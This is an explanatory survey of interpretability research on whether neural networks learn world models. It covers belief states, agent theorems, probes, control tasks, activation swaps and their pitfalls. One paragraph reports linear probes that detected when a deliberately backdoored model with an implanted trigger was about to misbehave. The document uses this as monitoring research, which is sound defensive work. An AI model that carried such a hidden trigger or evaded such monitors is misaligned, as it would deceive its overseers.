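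The fractal is less conclusive than it looks, because in Mess3 one can calculate the belief from the next-token probabilities with a linear formula. A network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same picture. A second process provides a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. It outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Distances between the beliefs in the network closely matched distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions, with an R² of 0.31. This is much better evidence than the fractal that the network keeps information about tokens beyond the next one.

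The researchers found the beliefs for this second process only when they combined the activations from all the layers. A transformer can predict this process perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly, and someone has built one by hand that does. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their networks use the beliefs. In 2025, Piotrowski and colleagues began to explain how the patterns arise, attributing them to a constrained form of belief updating.

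Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models trained on ordinary data. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes, 30 of them new. The models had to work out each process from the sequence, and their predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear maps recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in a model's activations with another, the model's predictions moved towards those the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

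The models' outputs would not have revealed any of this. The model that Balcells and colleagues examined most closely was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. The activations often contained better information than the outputs reflected. For some settings of the processes, however, the researchers found no sign of beliefs beyond what a very short history would give. It is also unclear whether information in the beliefs that does not affect the next prediction affects later ones.

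### Theorems about capable agents

Researchers have also studied what an agent must have learned if it acts well in many situations. The agent's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent bets on rain or dry weather, and we tell it that someone will prevent any rain with probability *q*. An agent that bets well switches to dry weather when (1 − *q*) times its original estimate of the chance of rain falls below 0.5. If it switches at *q* = 0.375, its original estimate must have been 0.8.

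In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) use such switching points to reconstruct a full causal model, including which variables affect which. The agent must choose well after any of a large set of changes to the variables in its environment, and it is told what has changed. Its decision must not affect the environment, and the best decision must depend on the environment. In almost all such cases, the agent's choices are enough to recover the causal relations and probabilities of everything that affects its payoff. If its choices fall slightly short of the best, they are still enough to recover an approximate model.

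Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. The theorem assumes good performance after the change, so a network trained only to copy a doctor's decisions on one ward could match them very well without this knowledge.

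Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assume that:

- The environment has finitely many states, its rules stay the same, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
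- For every goal of up to *n* successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The agent's choices then determine an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in one state leads to another. The error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for *n* = 101 and about 0.007 for *n* = 10,001. In practice, the agent only needs to be competent on a small set of test goals.

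For example, suppose pressing a lever sometimes opens a door. We give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with action L and then open the door at most *k* times in 100 presses, or start with action R and open it more than *k* times. A capable agent chooses the option that is more likely to succeed, so its choice switches from R to L as we raise *k*. If each press has a 0.7 probability of opening the door, an optimal agent switches at *k* = 70, so we can learn the probability from its choices without looking inside it.

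The same method recovers nothing from an agent that is good only at reaching immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without having learned the transition probabilities. Agents with longer-term goals may still lack accurate estimates of rare transitions.

These theorems establish a "world model" only in the weak sense that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules. Richens and colleagues state that the result does not show that the agent uses a model, for instance to plan. A huge lookup table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet the premises, much as Block's machine would pass the Turing test. One could extract the transition probabilities from the table's choices even if no part of the table represented them.

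*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the weakness clearer by extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot always see the state of the environment. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first action, the best strategy for the test goals is to move at random, so the agent only has to work out which goal is more likely to succeed, and it can reach that goal without ever finding out that it has. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav instead recover the rules that govern what the agent observes, assuming that the environment can be restarted.

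*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent with low average losses must distinguish between histories that call for opposite bets when the right bet is clearly better, because treating them alike means losing on at least one. Which histories it must distinguish depends on the bets it is offered. In the two-coin example, the best bet at even odds is always that the last result will repeat, so the agent only has to remember one toss. But suppose the agent must choose between betting on heads and entering a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. After two heads, the chance of another head is 0.805, so it should bet on heads. After a tail and then a head, the chance is only 0.605, so it should take the lottery. The agent now has to remember two tosses. Next-token training resembles the lottery case, because the error depends on the exact probability and not just on which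 token is most likely.

The theorems have two further limits for networks trained by imitation. They assume that the network is competent at goals, or after changes, that the training records may not cover. They also recover a model of the environment, not of the demonstrator. If a network copied a chess player and met the premises, its choices would encode the rules by which positions change, but it might choose its moves by a quite different process from the player's.

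### When predicting is harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether predicting all the text on the internet takes more intelligence than the people who wrote it had. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A writer can choose 83 and 97, multiply them and write "8051, 83, 97". The predictor is given 8051 first and has to factor it to predict 83. With much larger primes, multiplying is still easy, but factoring the product becomes very hard.

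The writer knows the primes before writing the product, just as the person with the coins knows which coin is in use. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if a network learned to perform it by thinking as humans do.

The example shows that perfect prediction can require more than human ability, but not that any network reaches that level. A network that cannot factor large numbers can spread its probability over many possible primes, and because such lists are rare, this adds very little to its average error. Prediction can also require less than writing. Someone who reports today's temperature has to read a thermometer, but a predictor needs only the probabilities of different readings. So perfect prediction is harder than writing in some cases, but "harder" isn't a good summary of the whole task.

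The inference from the task to how the network thinks is weaker. As with the Redescription Fallacy, a description of the task does not specify how a system performs it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* notes that a person is a predictor of the next sensation at the same level of description at which a language model is a next-token predictor. Still, Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to assume that a network that predicts people well must work as they do.

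Predicting people may nevertheless require information about their minds. To predict the next word of an unsigned message, a reader has to infer who is writing and what the writer knows. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory of belief states to several agents that exchange information, and shows that each agent's beliefs form part of the belief state of the whole system. An ideal predictor of a conversation could therefore need to represent that a speaker believes a shop is open, while giving a high probability to the shop being closed.

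### Why compact procedures have an advantage

A network has limited parameters and limited training data. A lookup table for the last 20 coin tosses needs 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, while the update rule needs one stored number and a short formula. Many long sequences will be rare or absent in the training data, which leaves little basis for filling in their table entries, but the rule applies to all of them. Training can replace a memorised solution with a computed one, as in modular addition.

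This favours compact procedures, but it doesn't guarantee the right one. The eight-entry table for the last three tosses is compact too, and its average error is within about 0.001 of the best possible. Rounding 38 up to 40 is no more complicated than carrying a 1. Networks can also predict orbits well without using Newton's law.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested the preference for compactness directly. They ran five artificial processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Each process had a three-dimensional hidden state. A belief about all five together takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers, but separate beliefs about each take 5 × 2 = 10. Because the processes were independent, the ten numbers lost no information.

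About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained transformer's activations. Representing the joint belief would have required 135 dimensions to account for the same share. Wider networks, with 480 dimensions available, gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the smaller representation.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. Because an observer could no longer tell which tokens were genuine, the beliefs about the five processes became linked, and keeping them separate lost information. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy, but with 20% of tokens replaced, they stayed close to the compact version. A bias toward compactness can therefore lead a network to treat parts as separate when an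 ideal predictor would not.

For natural language, or even a board game, an exact belief state would have more dimensions than the network, so the 2024 experiments by Shai and colleagues offer no direct comparison. Anything a large language model tracks must therefore be an approximation, and many different approximations can give nearly the same prediction error.

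## Reading a process's variables from a network's activations

To find out which approximation a network has learned, researchers examine its activations. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small function trained to predict a variable from the activations. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate. However, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the variable, not that the network uses it.

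### A probing experiment

Suppose we want to know whether the adding network keeps track of the carry. We first label each problem. 47 + 38 gets a 1 because the final digits make 15, and 41 + 38 gets a 0. We then run the network on every problem and record the activations in one layer, say 64 numbers, just before it answers. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

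score = w1h1 + w2h2 + … + w64h64 + b.

The probe predicts a carry if the score is positive. Training adjusts its 64 weights and constant to fit the labels, while the network's own parameters stay fixed. We then test the probe on problems it wasn't trained on, because a probe with many weights can fit a small set of labels by chance.

The probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. A carry occurs in 45% of the problems, so always predicting "no carry" is right 55% of the time. We can also train the same kind of probe on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, or directly on the input. If the input has a separate entry for each possible digit in each position, a linear probe on the input can detect the carry perfectly. It weights each final digit by its value, adds the two results and subtracts 9.5. This gives 5.5 for 47 + 38 and −0.5 for 41 + 38, and it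 is positive exactly when there is a carry. A probe could therefore score perfectly on the activations of a network that never computes the carry, such as the one that rounds 38 up to 40, as long as those activations preserve the final digits.

### Control tasks

A probe might also learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set, so "run" might be labelled an adverb in every sentence. Knowing English doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

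A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Activations | Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
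| Untrained layers | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large non-linear probe predicts random labels almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The layers in the last row had random parameters and ran on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, yet the probe's accuracy was only 0.3 points lower than with ELMo's second layer. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so recognising the word is often enough to label it. Selectivity distinguishes ELMo's second layer from the random layers better than accuracy does. Words are harder to recognise from ELMo's second layer, but the probe still labels them correctly, so it must rely more on other information, such as context.

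However, selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and this probe got 74.5% on random labels. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but another of the paper's tests gave the opposite result.

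A control task also rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, so they detected more than position.

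*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, recommends using control tasks, choosing the simplest probe that works, and repeating runs with different random starting points. It also describes a method that scores probes on accuracy and complexity together, which measures how easily a probe can extract a variable rather than just whether it can.

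### The sentiment neuron

A probe can be as simple as reading one number. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for positive and negative reviews. By comparing a single neuron's activation with a threshold, they could tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 92.30% accuracy. A linear probe on all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%. When they held this single neuron at 1 during text generation, the network produced positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, the network produced negative ones, though some still contained positive sentences.

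The sentiment neuron is less special than these figures suggest, because information about sentiment is spread across the network. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest trained a probe on all the other neurons. It scored 91.87% on short film reviews, about as well as a probe on the full set, which scored 91.76%. Probes on 100 randomly chosen neurons usually beat the sentiment neuron alone. These results don't contradict the neuron's effect on generated text, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the probe's inputs, not from the network.

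They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every short review cut the accuracy of the probe on all the neurons from 91.8% to 52.2%. The activations at the end of a review may therefore reflect the tone of the last few words more than the reviewer's opinion.

### A definition of a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use the sentiment neuron as an example for a definition that builds on probing. They express it as a diagram:

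```
X ──f1──▶ Z ──f2──▶ Y
▲         │         │
α         g         h
│         ▼         ▼
W ──φ1──▶ M ──φ2──▶ A
```

W is the world, here the reviewers and their opinions. A process of observation, α, turns the world into the network's input X, the text of the reviews. The first part of the network, f1, computes the activations Z, and the rest, f2, turns them into the output Y, the probabilities for the next character. M is a simplified model of the world, here just the reviewer's sentiment. The probe g reads M from the activations, and φ1 gives its correct value, for instance through a person's judgement of the review. The network contains the world model M if both routes from W to M give the same result for every state of the world *w*:

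φ1(*w*) = g(f1(α(*w*))).

In practice, the two sides only have to agree approximately. Both φ1 and g must come from a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear functions for g. Without this limit, one could pick any g and define M as its output, much as one can find any algorithm in any network by using an unrestricted alignment map.

A network can still satisfy the definition for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

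A world model is **learned** if no comparably simple function can read it directly from the input. The carry fails this condition, but in the same-or-different task, the variable that records whether the first pair matches meets it. That variable is 1 for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Any linear function has the same total over the first two inputs as over the last two, but the correct totals are 2 and 0, so no linear function of the input can compute the variable. After the small network's first layer, the linear formula 1 − h1 − h2 gives the right value every time.

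Simple statistics of text can contain a surprising amount of information about the world. Counts of how often words appear near each other are one example, since linear combinations of them capture relations such as that between a country and its capital. Li and colleagues therefore think more work is needed to show that language models have learned the geography that probes find in them. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined word vectors, which represent each word with one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. The vectors of eastern places are closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors of western places are closer to those of words tied to American universities, such as "purdue". For many individual words, closeness to a place's vector correlates with the place's coordinates, at up to 0.45.

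*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that, in word-vector models, the statistics of which words occur together arrange cyclic time in a circle and places on a curved sheet. Linear probes can easily read dates and coordinates from these shapes. Large language models show the same patterns, so a map inside one is weak evidence that the model does more than summarise which words occur together.

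A series of measurements can also reveal variables that were not measured directly. The state of a pendulum consists of its angle and its speed. If a network receives only a series of angles, the difference between two successive angles already gives the speed approximately, so finding the speed in the network's activations is less impressive than it may look. A theorem by Floris Takens generalises this: if a system's state has *n* dimensions, then under mild conditions 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of one quantity (five angles, for the pendulum) are enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth, reversible change of coordinates. That change need not be linear, so a linear probe may still fail on the raw measurements and succeed on the activations. This matters for networks trained on planetary orbits.

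A world model is **emergent** if no comparably simple function can read it from the output. Sentiment is not emergent in a network trained to label reviews as positive or negative, because the label already gives it. The fractal of belief states in Mess3 is not emergent either, because a linear formula gives the beliefs from the next-token probabilities. The variable for whether the first pair matches is emergent, because the answer can be "yes" whether or not the pair matches.

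**Causal.** A network could keep a learned, emergent model in one half of its activations while its later layers read only the other half. To be causal, the model must determine some aspect of the output. In the diagram, this aspect is A, such as the sentiment of the generated text, and h reads it from the output. The function φ2 predicts A from M, and for activations *z* the prediction must be correct:

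φ2(g(*z*)) = h(f2(*z*)).

M is causally complete if it determines the entire output. In the same-or-different network, the information about whether each pair matches is causally complete because it determines the answer. The sentiment neuron is not causally complete because it affects the tone of a review without determining each character.

This equation can hold on ordinary inputs even if the network does not use the model. Suppose the activations contain two copies of a variable and the later layers use only one. The copies always have the same value, so the unused copy predicts the output just as well. Li and colleagues therefore suggest also checking the equation on activations that the network would not normally produce.

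A **local** world model works only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues give the example of a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain. Its activations contained the resulting situation, but there was no evidence that this held for other kinds of text. They suspect that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems. The same-or-different network also has only a local model, because for a first pair of 200 and 0, the formula 1 − h1 − h2 gives −199, which corresponds to neither "match" nor "differ".

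### Information, use and misrepresentation

Philosophers have long asked what makes a state of a brain or machine represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three requirements from their work. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and they can misrepresent the property. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the error by saying that BERT misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some part of BERT carries information about parts of speech, affects the grammaticality judgement and can be wrong.

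A probe tests only the first requirement. Its average error *L* sets a minimum for the information that the activations *h* carry about a property *P*:

I(*P*; *h*) ≥ H(*P*) − *L*.

Here H(*P*) is the uncertainty about the property before one sees the activations. For the carry it is 0.688, in the same units as the training error. If the probe's average error is 0.1, the activations contain at least 0.688 − 0.1 = 0.588 units of information about the carry. A poor probe gives a low minimum, but the activations may still contain the information.

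Harding proposes testing whether a network uses information by removing it from the activations, changing as little else as possible, and checking whether the network does worse. The test for misrepresentation is to correct the supposed mistake. For example, BERT might reject a sentence because it represents the noun "waltzes" as a verb. If changing the activations to represent "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT accept the sentence, that supports the explanation. A probe classifying "waltzes" as a verb is not enough evidence, because the probe may have made the mistake instead of BERT.

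In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate why information alone cannot identify misrepresentation. People wearing glasses that flip their view at first reach the wrong way for objects, although their visual systems carry as much information about the objects' locations as anyone else's. Baker and colleagues also distinguish information from its format. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before a linear function could read the object's identity. A successful linear probe therefore shows that information is present in a convenient format, but not that anything in the network uses it.

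*Representation in large language models* leaves out one of the three requirements, misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or failure by itself. It still requires the information to play a role in behaviour, and a probe cannot establish that it does.

### Readable but unused

Probes can often read variables that the network does not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count simple shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. In the final layers, probes could read the total from the activations for a single shape more than 90% of the time, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly, but copying one shape's activations from an image with two shapes into an image with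 one changed the answer from 1 to 2. Someone relying on probes alone would have looked for the counting mechanism in the wrong layers.

Language models can also give a wrong answer even when the right one can be read from their activations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on cases where a model had chosen the wrong value from about 50 candidates. The probe recovered the right value from the final layer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

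The weights of an accurate probe do not show what the model uses either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features that best matched the probe's direction did not necessarily affect the model's behaviour. Considering when each feature was active helped the researchers find more of the features that affected behaviour, but they still had to change the features to confirm which ones did. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports similar mismatches in two models that process images and text. In one, probes worked about equally well across the layers, but interventions had an effect only in certain layers. In the other, probes worked in particular layers,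 but intervening on a single direction had no effect.

Information in a network's activations can be useful for monitoring even if the network doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected when a model with a deliberately implanted trigger was about to misbehave. The probes separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly, and their usefulness did not depend on whether the model used the information they read.

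### What probes miss

A linear probe can miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. After they adjusted the probes for selectivity, the best non-linear one reached 92.8% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. They concluded that some information about sentence structure is not linearly accessible. But the non-linear probe was also less selective, so part of its advantage may have come from what the probe itself learned.

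The wide success of linear probes suggests that many variables have a linear form, and *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes this to constraints in the networks' architecture. But a variable may still be present when a linear probe fails, and Barez and colleagues list inferring its absence from that failure among the improper uses of probing.

Probes also cannot find a variable that nobody has thought to label. In the network that rounds 38 up to 40, a researcher looking for a carry would probably find one, but would have no reason to look for the 2 that the network later subtracts. Sparse autoencoders can extract features without labels, though someone still has to work out what each feature means. In experiments cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear probes when the variable was already known. The sentiment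 neuron developed without labels, but Radford and colleagues found it because they were testing the network on reviews that people had already sorted by sentiment.

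## Changing internal states to see whether they are used

A probe cannot show whether a network uses the information that the probe reads. To find out, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note that networks suit such experiments because researchers know every parameter and can repeat an intervention as often as they like. The results are still easy to misread, because an intervention can change the output through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

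### Removing, swapping, searching and steering

**Ablation** tests whether a network's output depends on a particular part. The researcher replaces the part's activations with zeros, or with activations from unrelated inputs, and measures how much the output changes. If one neuron in the adding network stores the carry, holding it at 0 should leave the answer to 41 + 38 at 79 but change the answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75. An error this specific is good evidence that the network uses the neuron to carry, while a general loss of accuracy is weaker evidence because almost any damage could cause it.

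**Swapping** activations between inputs, the interchange intervention described earlier, tests whether a part carries a particular variable. Researchers also call it activation patching. They can swap a whole vector of activations or only part of it. To swap along a single direction *v* (a vector of length 1), they move the base's activations *h* until they extend as far along *v* as the source's do:

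*h*_new = *h*_base + (*v* · *h*_source − *v* · *h*_base) *v*.

Everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was.

**Distributed alignment search** learns which directions to swap. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe the steps:

1. Multiply the activations by an adjustable, invertible matrix *W* to get new coordinates, *z* = *Wh*. Assign some coordinates to each of the algorithm's variables and leave the rest unassigned.
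2. Run the network on a base and a source. Replace one variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source, convert back with the inverse of *W*, and let the network finish.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer after the same swap, and adjust *W* to make the network give that answer a higher probability.
4. After many such pairs, measure the accuracy on new ones.

In the earlier example of swapping the carry, the search rewards any *W* that makes the network answer 89, regardless of how the network produces that answer. This causes most of the problems below.

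**Steering** tests whether shifting a network's activations along a direction is enough to change its behaviour. The researcher replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, such as positive and negative reviews. Steering needs neither a hypothesised algorithm nor matched pairs of inputs, so it's easy to use on open-ended text.

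### How a language model tracks what characters believe

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used swaps to study how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains. The model got about 95% of such questions right.

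The hypothesised algorithm relies on the order in which things appear:

1. Label each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At each drink, store the labels of its character and container beside the drink's own label.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, find the drink stored with their labels and fetch that drink's label, "second".
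4. Use this label to find the drink itself, and answer "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps lookbacks. In each, the network keeps one copy of a label beside the information and another where that information will be used. Attention matches the two copies and brings the information forward. This arrangement suits a model that processes the story before the question, because the question determines which facts matter.

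To test the last step, they used a second story in which Carla fills a cup with tea and then Bob fills a bottle with water. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the final token from the run on this story into the run on the original one. If the activations carry the word itself, the model should now answer "tea". If they carry only the label "first", it should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is not the answer to either story. If they carry neither, it should still answer "coffee".

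The answer was consistently "beer" when they swapped activations in layers 34 to 52, and "tea" in all 80 test pairs when they swapped them after layer 56. The model therefore settles which drink it needs before it fetches the word. Other swaps tested the earlier steps:

| Activations swapped | What they should carry | Predicted answer | Layers where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks' activations held fixed | their own labels | beer | 20–34 |
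| Drinks | labels of the character, container and drink | beer | 33–38 (best match) |
| Final token | label of the right drink | beer | 34–52 |
| Final token | the drink itself | tea | after 56 |

For the swap at the drinks, the second story had the same two sentences as the original, in reverse order. Both stories give "coffee" on their own, so the answer "beer" must come from the labels. In the test on characters and containers, the drinks must be held fixed, because otherwise both copies of each label change together and still match, and the answer remains "coffee", as the algorithm predicts.

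The researchers also added sentences about who can see whom. In the original story Carla cannot observe Bob, so the answer about Bob's bottle is "unknown". Swapping in activations from a story where she can observe him made the model name the drink. This worked at the added sentence in layers 10 to 23 and at the question after layer 31. Between those layers, it worked only when the researchers swapped the activations at both places, as expected if the model was matching two copies of a label. They are less sure what information this third lookback fetches.

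The main swaps worked with whole activation vectors as well as with small learned parts of them, so the result does not depend on a learned search. In an earlier version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues report that 14 of the 8,192 dimensions in each vector were enough for the swap at the drinks. They found similar mechanisms in two other models and on an existing set of belief stories.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the algorithm, at least for stories of this kind where it answers correctly. The evidence about belief itself is weaker. Characters in the stories either know what a container holds or have no belief about it, so most of the swaps show how the model links a person, a container and a drink. The experiments also do not establish that people use the same procedure when they read or write.

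### Compensation after an ablation

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can make up for an ablation. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured how much each layer added to the score of the model's highest-scoring next token. After they ablated the attention step in one layer, a later attention step often added more than before. The late layers that normally lower this token's score also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

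Ablating a layer that adds 10 points to a token's score might lower the final score by only 3, because other parts of the network can make up the difference. Judging the layer by the ablation alone would then greatly underestimate its part in the normal computation. Likewise, the adding network could use a carry neuron on every problem and still add almost as well without it, if another part took over.

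This model developed such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that would encourage them by switching off random parts of the network during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same incomplete repair in the model Pythia-1B for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention step. A weak effect from ablating a part is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use it.

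### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

The opposite error is to conclude that a network uses a direction when it doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that outputs its input *x*. Its three hidden neurons have activations *h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The first neuron contains *x* but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

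Suppose the base is 3 and the source is 5. Swapping the first neuron alone gives (5, 0, 3) and an output of 3, so nothing changes. Swapping the second alone also changes nothing, since it is 0 in both runs. But swapping along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives

*h* = (4, 1, 3) and *y* = 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

We would expect exactly this output if the direction carried *x*. The difference in the first neuron has activated the second.

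Other tests give the same false result. A probe can read *x* from this direction. If we ablate the direction when the input is 3, the activations become (1.5, −1.5, 3) and the output falls to 0. Steering along the direction also changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. As in the earlier test with Juana and Kristi, one of two named people gives something away and the model has to name the other. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning the preference disappeared. Earlier research had found that the neurons in the second step of layer 8 contributed little to this task. They nevertheless used distributed alignment search to find a direction in those neurons' activations along which a swap reduced the preference by 46.7%. Swapping all of the neurons' activations strengthened the preference by 8%.

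These 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on later layers. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. When they ran the same test on a direction in the main vector that passes from layer to layer, the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Further experiments supported the view that the model uses this second direction.

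One objection to the toy example is that a suitable change of coordinates puts the misleading direction in the place of the third neuron, so calling one of them dormant depends partly on how the network is described. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, but point out that the same change in GPT-2 would mix activations from separate components. This makes the GPT-2 case more convincing. Other researchers have disputed how common such cases are.

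Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing every learned swap with a swap of the whole vector at the same place. On the CausalGym benchmark, swaps learned by distributed alignment search typically scored two to three times as high as whole-vector swaps. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping parts at right angles to each other add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest has the opposite effect on the output.

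The larger effect came mostly from how the search was trained. When Tanyel and Ayvaz retrained it to match the effect the network itself produces, rather than to make the target answer as probable as possible, most of the excess disappeared. The comparison would have exposed the misleading direction in GPT-2 but not the one in the toy network, where swapping all three neurons also changes the output from 3 to 5.

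### Activations outside their normal range

Swaps can create combinations of activations that no input produces. Suppose two neurons' activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that this happens for most shapes, given enough swaps. They also found abnormal activations in practice with several common methods, including distributed alignment search. If the abnormal part doesn't affect later layers, most conclusions still hold. If it activates a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs, the network may give the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

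In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to test whether learned searches use them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' normal behaviour. The researchers could then switch them off to see which swaps depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes relied mainly on the planted units.

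Measuring how far the swapped activations lay from normal ones did not expose these cases. On this task, swaps that worked through a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal than the genuine successes. Liu and Chen did better by forcing neurons in later layers to stay within their normal ranges and checking how much of the effect disappeared. This was unreliable for the fourth kind of pathway, in which each neuron stayed within its normal range but the combination was abnormal.

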